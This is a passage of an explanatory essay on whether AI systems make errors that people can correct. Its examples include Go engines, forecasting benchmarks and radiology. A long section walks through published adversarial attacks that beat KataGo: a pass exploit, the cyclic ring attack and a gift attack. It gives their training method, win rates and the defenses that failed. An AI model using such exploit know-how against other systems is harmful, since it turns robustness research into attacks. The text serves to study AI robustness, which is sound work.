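Over all positions, the programs appeared to make four times as many errors as the professionals. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the excess to two causes. Programs that are far ahead make "slack" moves, which give up points for safety, as AlphaGo did against Lee Sedol. Programs also often play on in lost games, where professionals would resign, and try desperate invasions that lose still more points.

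To remove these cases, the researchers ended each game's record once either player's chance of winning rose above 90%. In the contested positions that remained, the programs' error rate was less than half the professionals'. The programs had therefore made most of their apparent errors after the game was no longer close. This doesn't show how those errors divide among slack moves, desperate moves, and blunders by weak programs.

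The comparison of contested positions may also make the programs look better than they are. Their games stopped being close sooner, so more of their contested positions came from early in the game, when professionals make almost no errors either. KataGo may also overrate moves by programs that resemble it, and such programs share a tendency to misjudge certain groups of stones, which attackers have exploited. The error rates don't measure efficiency relative to people, because KataGo found these errors and a professional might not have noticed any of them.

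### Efficient for whom, and where?

In ordinary chess positions, a current engine is close to efficient relative to any person without one. Even a grandmaster who overruled it would usually be wrong, so players trust its moves. But in a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent cannot break through, a club player who understands why the defense holds may be able to correct the engine's evaluation and sometimes its move.

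A correspondence player with an engine and several days to think is better able to spot an engine's errors than an unaided player, and may still find improvements by searching further, consulting a second engine or concentrating on a blocked position. The high number of draws in correspondence chess suggests that any remaining advantage over the engine alone seldom changes a result, but doesn't show that there is none.

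## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents?

Someone who hopes to correct a chess engine usually has to wait for a blocked position. In Go, researchers have trained a program to steer games into positions that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, misjudges (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). The program won nearly every game against KataGo, but it loses to amateurs.

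### The game and the program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once. When two groups without two eyes trap each other, the one that runs out of liberties first is usually lost, and players can work out which one by counting liberties.

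KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to each possible next move. The search tries out the more likely moves and replies, then applies the network to the positions they lead to. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. By playing against itself, KataGo trained its network to predict which moves the search would choose and which side would win. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, the network they attacked plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any person.

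### Training against a frozen copy

In self-play, both players are the same program and improve together. Wang and colleagues instead froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access, which corresponds to the "oracle access" in Dwork and colleagues' medical audit. When the adversary searched for a move, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program searches as if its opponent would choose moves the way it does.

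The adversary started with a random network, so it would have lost every game against the finished KataGo and learned little. It therefore trained first against an early version of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to KataGo with more search.

The earliest successful attack exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed. Under the rules KataGo trained with, an empty area doesn't count for a player while enemy stones remain in it, so the adversary's corner was enough to win. This trick won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The trick is arguably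 a scoring technicality, and it was easy to block. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a flaw in how KataGo plays. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary then surrounds from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the ring.

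This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched version, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last figure comes from only 50 games, but the true rate is very probably above half. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical defense.

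More search helps so little because the search relies on the network's estimates. Until it reaches the capture itself, the search is evaluating positions that still contain the ring, so it repeats the network's mistake. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before it loses the ring. Anyone who recognizes the attack can tell long before then that the estimate is much too high, so KataGo is not epistemically efficient relative to that person in these games.

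The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the adversary does not win by being better at Go. Training it took 14% as much compute as training KataGo by the original estimate, and 10% by a later one. An attacker with as much compute as KataGo used could train an equally strong program and expect to win half the games. KataGo's exploitability must be close to the maximum, because an opponent can beat it almost every time.

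### How people learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program that other people were running. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

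*Vision transformer*, one of the team's web pages, lists five other strong programs that are vulnerable to cyclic attacks: ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. The adversary did poorly against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. But people could understand why the attack worked and adapt it to a new opponent.

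Later attacks were harder to copy. *Positional adversarial training*, another of the team's pages, reports that Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to win with one of them against a newer KataGo at 512 visits. In the game he won, he timed a threat to some of KataGo's other stones to coincide with its last chance to save the ring. With a different version of the attack, which makes a larger ring, he won at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

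### Three defenses

The cyclic attack is easy to describe, and a person can teach a beginner to stop it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to get a superhuman program to learn to stop it too.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from handmade positions based on the attack, and they later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. After a year, the original adversary could no longer win a game. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. It won less often when KataGo searched more, with a win rate of 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

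The developers added positions from this attack as well, and its win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The researchers then retrained an earlier adversary against the May 2024 version of KataGo, and the retrained adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The retraining used less than 1% of the computing that had gone into that version.

The researchers also automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, they trained a defender, a copy of KataGo, until it reliably beat the current adversary, then trained the adversary to beat that defender. With a moderate amount of search, each new defender won over 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and it could still beat the earlier ones. Yet after the ninth round, the last adversary won 42% of games against the last defender at 65,536 visits. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders,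 so more rounds would have required a lot more computing. The last defender had also become somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, losing about two-thirds of its games to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The design of the network may also have been at fault. All the vulnerable programs probably used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighboring points and pass it across the board layer by layer. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group will survive, and that this method fails for larger groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits, its estimated strength is slightly above the best human rating on record, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained adversary still beat it 78% of the time.

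| Defended program | Attack's wins at 65,536 visits | Attack's training cost as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with handmade positions, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo with handmade positions, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | 78% | 467% |

The last compute figure is misleading because most of that compute went into the earlier attack on KataGo. The extra training against the transformer took less compute than the transformer's own training, which was short.

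This result is strong evidence that the flaw isn't limited to convolutional networks. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board, where a network has to relate points over shorter distances to recognize the whole shape. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also report that other researchers got a partial improvement with ResTNet, a hybrid of the two designs. ResTNet plays better than a convolutional network of similar size and handles a set of cyclic positions better, but it is still vulnerable.

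### Would a person have avoided the blunder?

Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if it never makes a losing blunder that a person would avoid. To make this precise, they imagine an all-knowing referee who watches the system and may hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The system is human-robust if the referee could never choose moments at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. The definition applies to a given set of opponents, because someone could build an opponent that resigns whenever a human takes over.

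None of the defended programs meets this standard. In the cyclic attacks, the group inside the ring has few liberties and cannot escape, so an amateur who took over in time could capture it. The researchers estimate that amateurs would make the right decision almost every time.

Human robustness is similar to instrumental efficiency, but it is harder for a program to achieve because a referee tells the person when to step in. Without the referee, a person who also overruled good moves might not improve the program's results. The difference hardly matters for rings any more, because anyone who has heard of the attack knows what to watch for.

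### Why self-play did not find the flaw

The self-correction argument requires an agent to look for its errors, but self-play gave KataGo almost no occasion to do so. When KataGo wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the copy it plays against makes the same mistake and does not try to capture the ring. The error therefore seldom loses a game, and training has little to correct. Logical inductors avoid this problem by including every possible trader in their market, while KataGo trained against one opponent with the same blind spots. In theory, an idealized form of self-play ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training had not come close to that after the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a single high-end chip.

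But lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because the defended programs did practice on rings. They learned to handle each version of the attack and then failed against the next, which might differ only in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. Pelrine and colleagues think these differences wouldn't matter to a human player, who needs to learn only once that a ring can die. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent rings as a feature even after many examples.

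Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring of stones was complete in one and open in the other. A few signals deep in the network changed sharply, and most of these were signals that later training on ring positions altered. So the network did respond to rings, but it had not learned a correct general rule for judging them, and it could not correct its estimate by searching longer.

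The programs have other weaknesses besides rings. One adversary used a "gift attack" to win 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group that should have died survives. The network's input includes the moves that this rule forbids, so it had the information needed to avoid the mistake. This makes the mistake a failure of reasoning, unlike the sober forecaster's mistake about Elga's cloud-seeding.

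### Does the observer include people with computers?

Many professionals practiced and analyzed games with KataGo after it appeared in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these flaws before they did. They needed a machine to play an enormous number of games against KataGo before a person could read the records and understand the idea. One might therefore say that KataGo was efficient relative to people until 2022, and that people with computers count as a different observer.

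This is partly right. But an amateur in 2021 who came across one of these rings could have counted its liberties and seen that KataGo's 99% estimate was wrong. People had no reason to look at such positions and no way to make KataGo enter them. KataGo was already inefficient relative to amateurs in these positions, although nobody knew it. Its record against human players was good evidence that no one was about to beat it, but much weaker evidence that it made no errors a person could understand.

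The gift attack is a clearer case of an error that people can exploit only with a machine's help. Pelrine reproduced it against KataGo at one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could set up the positions, but KataGo did not offer the gift. The researchers suspect that the attack also requires balancing the value of moves all over the board, so that KataGo rates no other move as more urgent, and that people have trouble learning to do this precisely enough. At 512 visits, a person may be able to exploit KataGo only by consulting the adversary during the game.

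A claim that a program is efficient relative to people has to specify what tools they have and how long they may study the program. A stricter standard, which allows them computers and plenty of time, is more useful when someone has a motive to find errors, because an attacker will use whatever computers are available and can teach the result to others. It is also harder to verify that a program meets this standard. After the May 2024 update, the known attacks almost stopped working, so the program would have passed a test that used only those attacks, even though a new attack could beat it most of the time.

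### How much do rare positions matter?

A defender of KataGo can reply that such positions hardly ever arise in ordinary play. Its users had good reason to notice them, but years of games revealed none. The adversary also had to learn a fairly elaborate method, because simple scripted attacks did not work well against the patched program. On this view, a few odd positions are weak evidence of how well KataGo judges the positions that players care about.

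Recent results support the claim about KataGo's strength in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. He chose the handicap because he thought people could not beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost the first game and won the other two, but was not confident that he could do so consistently (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, in which it could reportedly consider 26,000 variations (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*). Pelrine, by contrast, could give an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and still win by using the cyclic attack.

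Shin thought he could see faults in KataGo's play even in this match. He guessed that its second move in the first game had lost about a point, though the move also made a month of his preparation useless. KataGo had no information about that preparation, so this benefit was luck and is no evidence against his guess. After the match he remarked that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. This could be a weakness in handicap games, because a program that models its opponent as equally strong has little reason to try a risky move that only a weaker player would answer wrongly.

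Some programs also misjudge positions that are common in ordinary play. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, but *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that the program often mishandled ladders, a zigzag chase that beginners learn. KataGo's developers dealt with ladders by giving the network an extra input that marks the stones a ladder can capture, so in this case people did improve a superhuman program by using their own knowledge of the game.

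The argument that these errors are rare is therefore reasonable for someone who uses KataGo to review a normal game. It fails when an opponent can influence which positions arise, as the adversary did when it produced its rings in almost every game. An error's frequency in ordinary play is a poor guide to how often it will occur once someone is looking for it.

KataGo has improved since these experiments. Its training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026, and *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says that KataGo has since released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often. Neither announcement is evidence of whether the new networks still have the flaw with rings. The ratings on the training site come from games between KataGo networks, which may all share the flaw, and the transformer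 that Tseng and colleagues trained was vulnerable too. Finding out would require training a new adversary against the 2026 networks.

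## How can one test whether people still add anything to an AI's predictions?

Researchers found KataGo's errors by training an opponent to look for them. A system that forecasts elections or reads X-rays usually has no opponent, but people eventually learn the outcomes and can then calculate whether human judgment would have improved its predictions. A person who is usually less accurate than an AI may still notice things the AI misses, so comparing their accuracy isn't enough.

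### How a worse forecaster can help

Suppose an AI and a person both forecast tomorrow's temperature, and neither tends to be too high or too low. The AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree and the person's 2 degrees. We combine the forecasts by giving the person's a weight w and the AI's the remaining 1 − w. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the combined forecast has an error variance of

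(1 − w)² + 4w² + 4ρw(1 − w),

which is smallest when

w = (1 − 2ρ) / (5 − 4ρ).

The AI's error variance on its own is 1, so anything lower is an improvement.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Error variance of the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

When a person's error variance is four times the AI's and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the best weighted average of their forecasts gives the person about a seventh of the weight and has about 9% less error variance than the AI's forecast alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the person adds nothing, because the person's error behaves like the AI's error plus unrelated noise. At 0.8, the person's best weight is negative, because the person makes much the same errors as the AI but exaggerates them. So if the person's forecast is higher than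 the AI's, the AI's is probably too high already.

However, the weight has to be right. A simple average of the two forecasts at a correlation of 0.2 has an error variance of 1.45, far higher than the AI's alone. So finding no gain from averaging an AI's forecasts with people's does not show that the people had nothing to add.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, distinguish "replacement advantage", which is whether one forecaster is more accurate than another, from "combination value", which is how much the best combination improves on the existing forecast. Let d be the person's forecast minus the AI's, and e the AI's forecast minus the outcome. The combination value is then

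E[de]² / E[d²].

In the temperature example with a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.6² / 4.2, or about 0.09, as in the table. A large disagreement is useful only if it is related to the AI's error. If it is, the disagreement predicts the direction of that error on average, so the AI is not epistemically efficient relative to an observer who has both forecasts.

Tiwari and colleagues studied the reverse case, whether language models can improve existing forecasts from prediction markets, crowds of forecasters and statistical models. On 4,974 yes-or-no questions, the best of four language models had a Brier score 24.9% worse than the existing forecasts, yet adding the models' forecasts to the existing ones improved the score by 3.35%. The models made larger corrections where fewer people had taken part. In these tests the models forecast without seeing the existing forecast. When the researchers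 showed it to them first, the gain from combining the forecasts fell by about half. People who see an AI's forecast may likewise move toward it and leave out what they would have added, so a fair test records their forecasts before they see the AI's.

### Does the human forecast keep any weight?

Economists have long tested forecasts by regressing the outcome y on both of them:

y = a + b × (AI's forecast) + c × (person's forecast) + error.

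If c is zero, the person's forecast adds nothing to the AI's, and the AI's forecast is said to "encompass" the person's. Otherwise, the person's forecast still helps.

Such a test can mislead in several ways. If the AI is badly calibrated, the person's forecasts may get weight only because they shift the AI's in the right direction, and a simple recalibration could do the same. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recalibrated the existing forecasts before measuring any gain. Researchers also have to measure the gain on new questions, because adding a forecast nearly always improves the fit to old ones. In tests on past events, the AI may find the answer online. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose language-model agents search the news before forecasting, and estimates that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date.

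The same report tests how much weight the market price gets when combined with the AI's forecast. It requires both weights to be between 0 and 1 and to add up to 1. A lower Brier score means a more accurate forecast.

| Questions | AI alone | Market price alone | Combination | Weight on the price (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 market questions from the ForecastBench benchmark | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) |
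| 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |

On the first set, the price added nothing measurable. An efficient AI would produce this kind of result, but with only 76 questions, the data are also compatible with giving the price more than half the weight. On the second set, the best combination gave the price most of the weight and was more accurate than either forecast alone. The traders knew things that the AI's forecasts did not reflect, and the AI's forecasts also added information to the price.

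Estimates of the weight are noisy even with much more data. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed paper by developers of forecasting systems, estimated it for many language models on random halves of the ForecastBench questions. Rankings of the models by this weight had a reliability of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. A zero weight in one small study is therefore weak evidence that people have nothing to add.

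### Cases that no available model can tell apart

A single weight can also hide what people know. A doctor might improve an AI's predictions for one kind of patient and worsen them for another, so that the average weight is near zero. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for this by first grouping cases that the available models cannot tell apart. Let X be the data the models see, Y the outcome and F the class of available models. A group S is α-indistinguishable if

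| Cov(f(X), Y | X in S) | ≤ α for every model f in F,

so that within the group no model's predictions have more than a slight linear relation to the outcome. With a few models, one can sort the cases by the answers the models give. For larger classes, Alur and colleagues use a multicalibration algorithm.

The next step is to check whether a person's prediction Ŷ is related to the outcome Y within a group. If it is, the person adds information that the models' predictions lack. Alur and colleagues prove that a linear function of Ŷ then has a lower squared error in that group than any model in F. The improvement is at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)², less a small allowance for α.

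They applied this to 500 chest X-rays and eight programs from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to recognize atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The majority vote of five radiologists counted as the correct answer, and three other radiologists were the human forecasters. Overall, these three were about as accurate as the programs.

But all eight programs gave the answer "collapsed" for 148 patients, 29.6% of the total. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not.

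| Judge | Collapsed lungs recognized | Other lungs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| All eight programs | 100% | 0% |
| First radiologist | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Second radiologist | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Third radiologist | 93.4% | 19.0% |

For someone who guesses at random, the two rates add up to about 100%. The three radiologists' rates add up to 127%, 120% and 112%, so the radiologists could partly separate patients whom the programs had treated alike. Before the first radiologist answers, each of the 148 patients has a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. The chance rises to 79% if this radiologist says "yes" and falls to 49% if the answer is "no".

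Letting the radiologists overrule the programs would have helped much less. The first and third radiologists each classified 107 of the 148 patients correctly and the second 97, compared with 106 for the programs. The radiologists' judgment is more useful for improving the programs' probabilities than for replacing their diagnoses, unless missing a collapse is much more or much less harmful than wrongly reporting one.

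### Extra information or better reasoning?

Alur and colleagues' method doesn't show whether a person who can separate cases that the models cannot has more information or reasons better.

In the X-ray study, the radiologists and the programs saw only the image, so the radiologists' advantage must have come from how they read it rather than from extra facts about the patient. This advantage may be smaller than it looks, because other radiologists decided which answers were correct, and any habits that radiologists share would count as knowledge. The analysis also used yes-or-no answers, and the programs might have told some of the 148 patients apart if they had given probabilities.

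Emergency-room doctors have a clearer advantage in information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which combines nine facts about such a patient, to help decide whom to admit. At most levels of the score, doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still predicted which patients with the same score would suffer an adverse event. The researchers also sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups that matched on all nine facts. The doctors' decisions seemed to carry information within these groups too, although most groups were too small to give a reliable answer on their own. No program that uses only those nine facts can distinguish patients within such a group, however well it reasons, but the doctors could also examine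 the patients in person.

Missing information matters in forecasting too. *AIA Forecaster* reports a test on 64 live markets in which the system scored 0.10 with news search and 0.36 without it (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored better than the system did without search. Without search, the system lacked facts that any newspaper reader had, which put it in the same position as Elga's sober forecaster.

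### When people have the final say

Most experiments on people and AI show a person the AI's answer and let the person decide, rather than calculating the best weight. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

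When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this difference with one research team's experiments on two tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

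People who are worse at a task also seem to be worse at judging when to trust the AI, so they overrule it at the wrong times.

Even so, people in the hotel study may still have had something to add. Suppose that real and fake reviews are equally common and that people's errors are independent of the AI's. When a person agrees with the AI, the chance that the AI is right rises from 73% to 77%, and when the person disagrees, it falls to 69%. The person's opinion improves the probability estimate, so the AI is not epistemically efficient relative to someone who has that opinion. But the AI's answer is the best choice in both cases, so the better estimate changes no decision, as in the umbrella example.

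A newer review found the same pattern with generative AI, which includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone across 1,955 results. Only 171 of these results also included a measure of the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so errors may remain. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the review cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

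People also differ in how much they add. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study on the prediction market Polymarket in which the value of combining a person with AI depended on the person's abilities. An average contribution near zero may therefore include some people whose input the AI should use and others whose input it should ignore.

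### AI forecasters in late 2026

Forecasting is a good test of what people can add, because the questions vary widely and nobody knows the answers in advance. The usual human standard is superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027.

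ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. It generates dataset questions from statistical series, such as economic figures, and takes market questions from prediction platforms. In April 2026, superforecasters still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result.

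In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It reported that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The test for a difference in overall accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The institute also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human record that is no longer updated. The institute accepts that the extrapolation grows less reliable with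 time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

On September 5, an AI won one of Metaculus' seasonal cups for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems placed first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people placed third and fourth. This comparison does not rely on an old human baseline, but luck can greatly affect the results of a single tournament. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. It also points out that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so a tournament no longer compares AI with unaided people.

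These results cover ordinary questions about whether something will happen. A conditional question asks how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on them. Even if an AI is efficient on ordinary questions, its efficiency on conditional ones would therefore need a separate test.

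### Mixed crowds

Adding people to a crowd of AI forecasters has helped in some studies but not in others. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, compared 12 language models with 925 people on 31 questions and could not distinguish the two crowds' accuracy. In a second study, they gave two models the people's median forecast. This improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better, so the models had not made full use of the human forecast. Abels and Lenaerts also found in 2025 that mixed crowds beat crowds of only people or only models, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

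*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) provides the best evidence of people adding nothing. Models, 346 managers and three trained investors predicted which of 30 technology projects then raising money on Kickstarter would raise more. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, while people's rankings had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. No team of people and models beat the best model. But 30 projects is a small sample, and a real investor could not have been sure beforehand which model would do best.

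Which people one adds also matters. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared the average of several models with a live prediction market, where people respond to each other's bets. The models' Brier score was about twice the market's, even after an adjustment for the market's continuous updating. Schoenegger and colleagues had compared their models with volunteers who did not interact in this way.

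Adding similar models is a poor substitute for adding people. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so a less similar model can contribute more to a group. People's errors may be less like the models', but this advantage could shrink as models improve. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jeddi and others that language models with more accurate forecasts follow the forecasts of human crowds more closely.

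### Biases with a known direction

Some AI forecasters make errors that people can predict without knowing anything about the question. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, the models' average forecast was significantly above 50%, although only about half of the events happened. A person who knew this could have improved the forecasts by lowering them slightly.

*AIA Forecaster* describes another bias, in which language models give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right. Its developers correct this by multiplying the log odds by √3, which changes a forecast of 80% to 92% and 20% to 8%. The correction lowered the Brier score on one set of questions from 0.114 to 0.108. They took √3 from earlier research instead of fitting it to these questions, so the improvement is good evidence that the bias was predictable.

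Before pushing an AI's forecast further from 50%, an observer has to know which system made it and whether its developers have already built in that correction. The forecaster in *Tetlock Among the Machines* finds that current AI agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, and the correction would make an overconfident forecast worse.

### What equal accuracy leaves for people to add

If an AI and a group of superforecasters are equally accurate, this is a reason to doubt that the AI is efficient relative to them. Suppose both have a Brier score B, and let D be the average squared difference between their forecasts. The average of the two forecasts then has a score of exactly

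B − D/4.

This is better than either score unless the two always agree. For example, if both score 0.11 and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, D is 0.04 and the average scores 0.10, which is about 9% better.

The best weight on the human forecasts is zero only when the AI's score is better than theirs by exactly D. If people and the AI typically disagree by 10 percentage points, for instance, that lead is 0.01. The best weight is positive if the lead is smaller and negative if it is larger. A negative weight means that people's disagreements with the AI still predict its errors, but in the opposite direction.

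The ForecastBench results do not show that the AI systems clearly lead superforecasters, let alone by enough to match the disagreements between their forecasts. If the reported parity is real, superforecasters could probably still improve the AI's forecasts. The median forecast of several superforecasters may add something that no single member's forecast would.

People can also use market prices to correct an AI's predictions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis, reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, and that none had beaten the market price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. It also reports that 442 did worse than the price. Those 442 were not efficient relative to an observer who could read the price and knew their record, because that observer could have replaced their forecasts with the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters'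 median came closest to beating it.

According to the Hindustan Times article, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If this wasn't luck, Kalshi's prices were not efficient relative to his system. But he could have made these profits even if the system's forecasts contained errors that other people could predict.

None of these studies regresses outcomes on both the forecasts of the leading 2026 systems and new, independent forecasts by superforecasters. The institute's planned round could supply the human forecasts, provided the superforecasters do not see the AI's answers and they and the AI forecast the same questions on the same dates.

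## Can people predict where current AI systems fail?

Forecasting contests measure an AI system's average accuracy, but someone who asks a language model one question wants to know whether to trust that answer. Suppose the model has to add two 100-digit numbers and rearrange the letters "ngiotuq" into a word. A person might be able to do any of the following.

| Ability | Example | Does it contradict efficiency? |
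|---|---|---|
| Predict that the model will fail | "It will get this sum wrong." | Not by itself |
| Predict the direction of its error | "Its total will be too low." | Yes, epistemic efficiency |
| Recognize an error afterward | "That isn't a word." | Not by itself |
| Supply a better answer | "The word is 'quoting'." | Yes, instrumental efficiency |

A person can be sure that a model will get a sum wrong without knowing whether its total will be too high or too low, and without being able to do the sum. But on multiple-choice questions, predicting a failure can be enough to choose a better answer. If there are k options and the person knows nothing else about the subject, switching to another option improves the odds only when the chance of failure is above 1 − 1/k. That threshold is 50% with two options and 75% with four. A person who puts the chance of failure at 60% on a four-option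 question should keep the model's answer, because it has a 40% chance of being right and each of the others has only a 20% chance.

If a model reports its confidence, people who can predict its failures can also detect a directional bias. Suppose the model gives 90% confidence for its answers to a recognizable kind of question, and a person knows that half of those answers are wrong. Even if the person could not answer any of the questions, they can predict that the model's confidence will be too high, so the model is not epistemically efficient about its own success.

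### Guessing from a few answers

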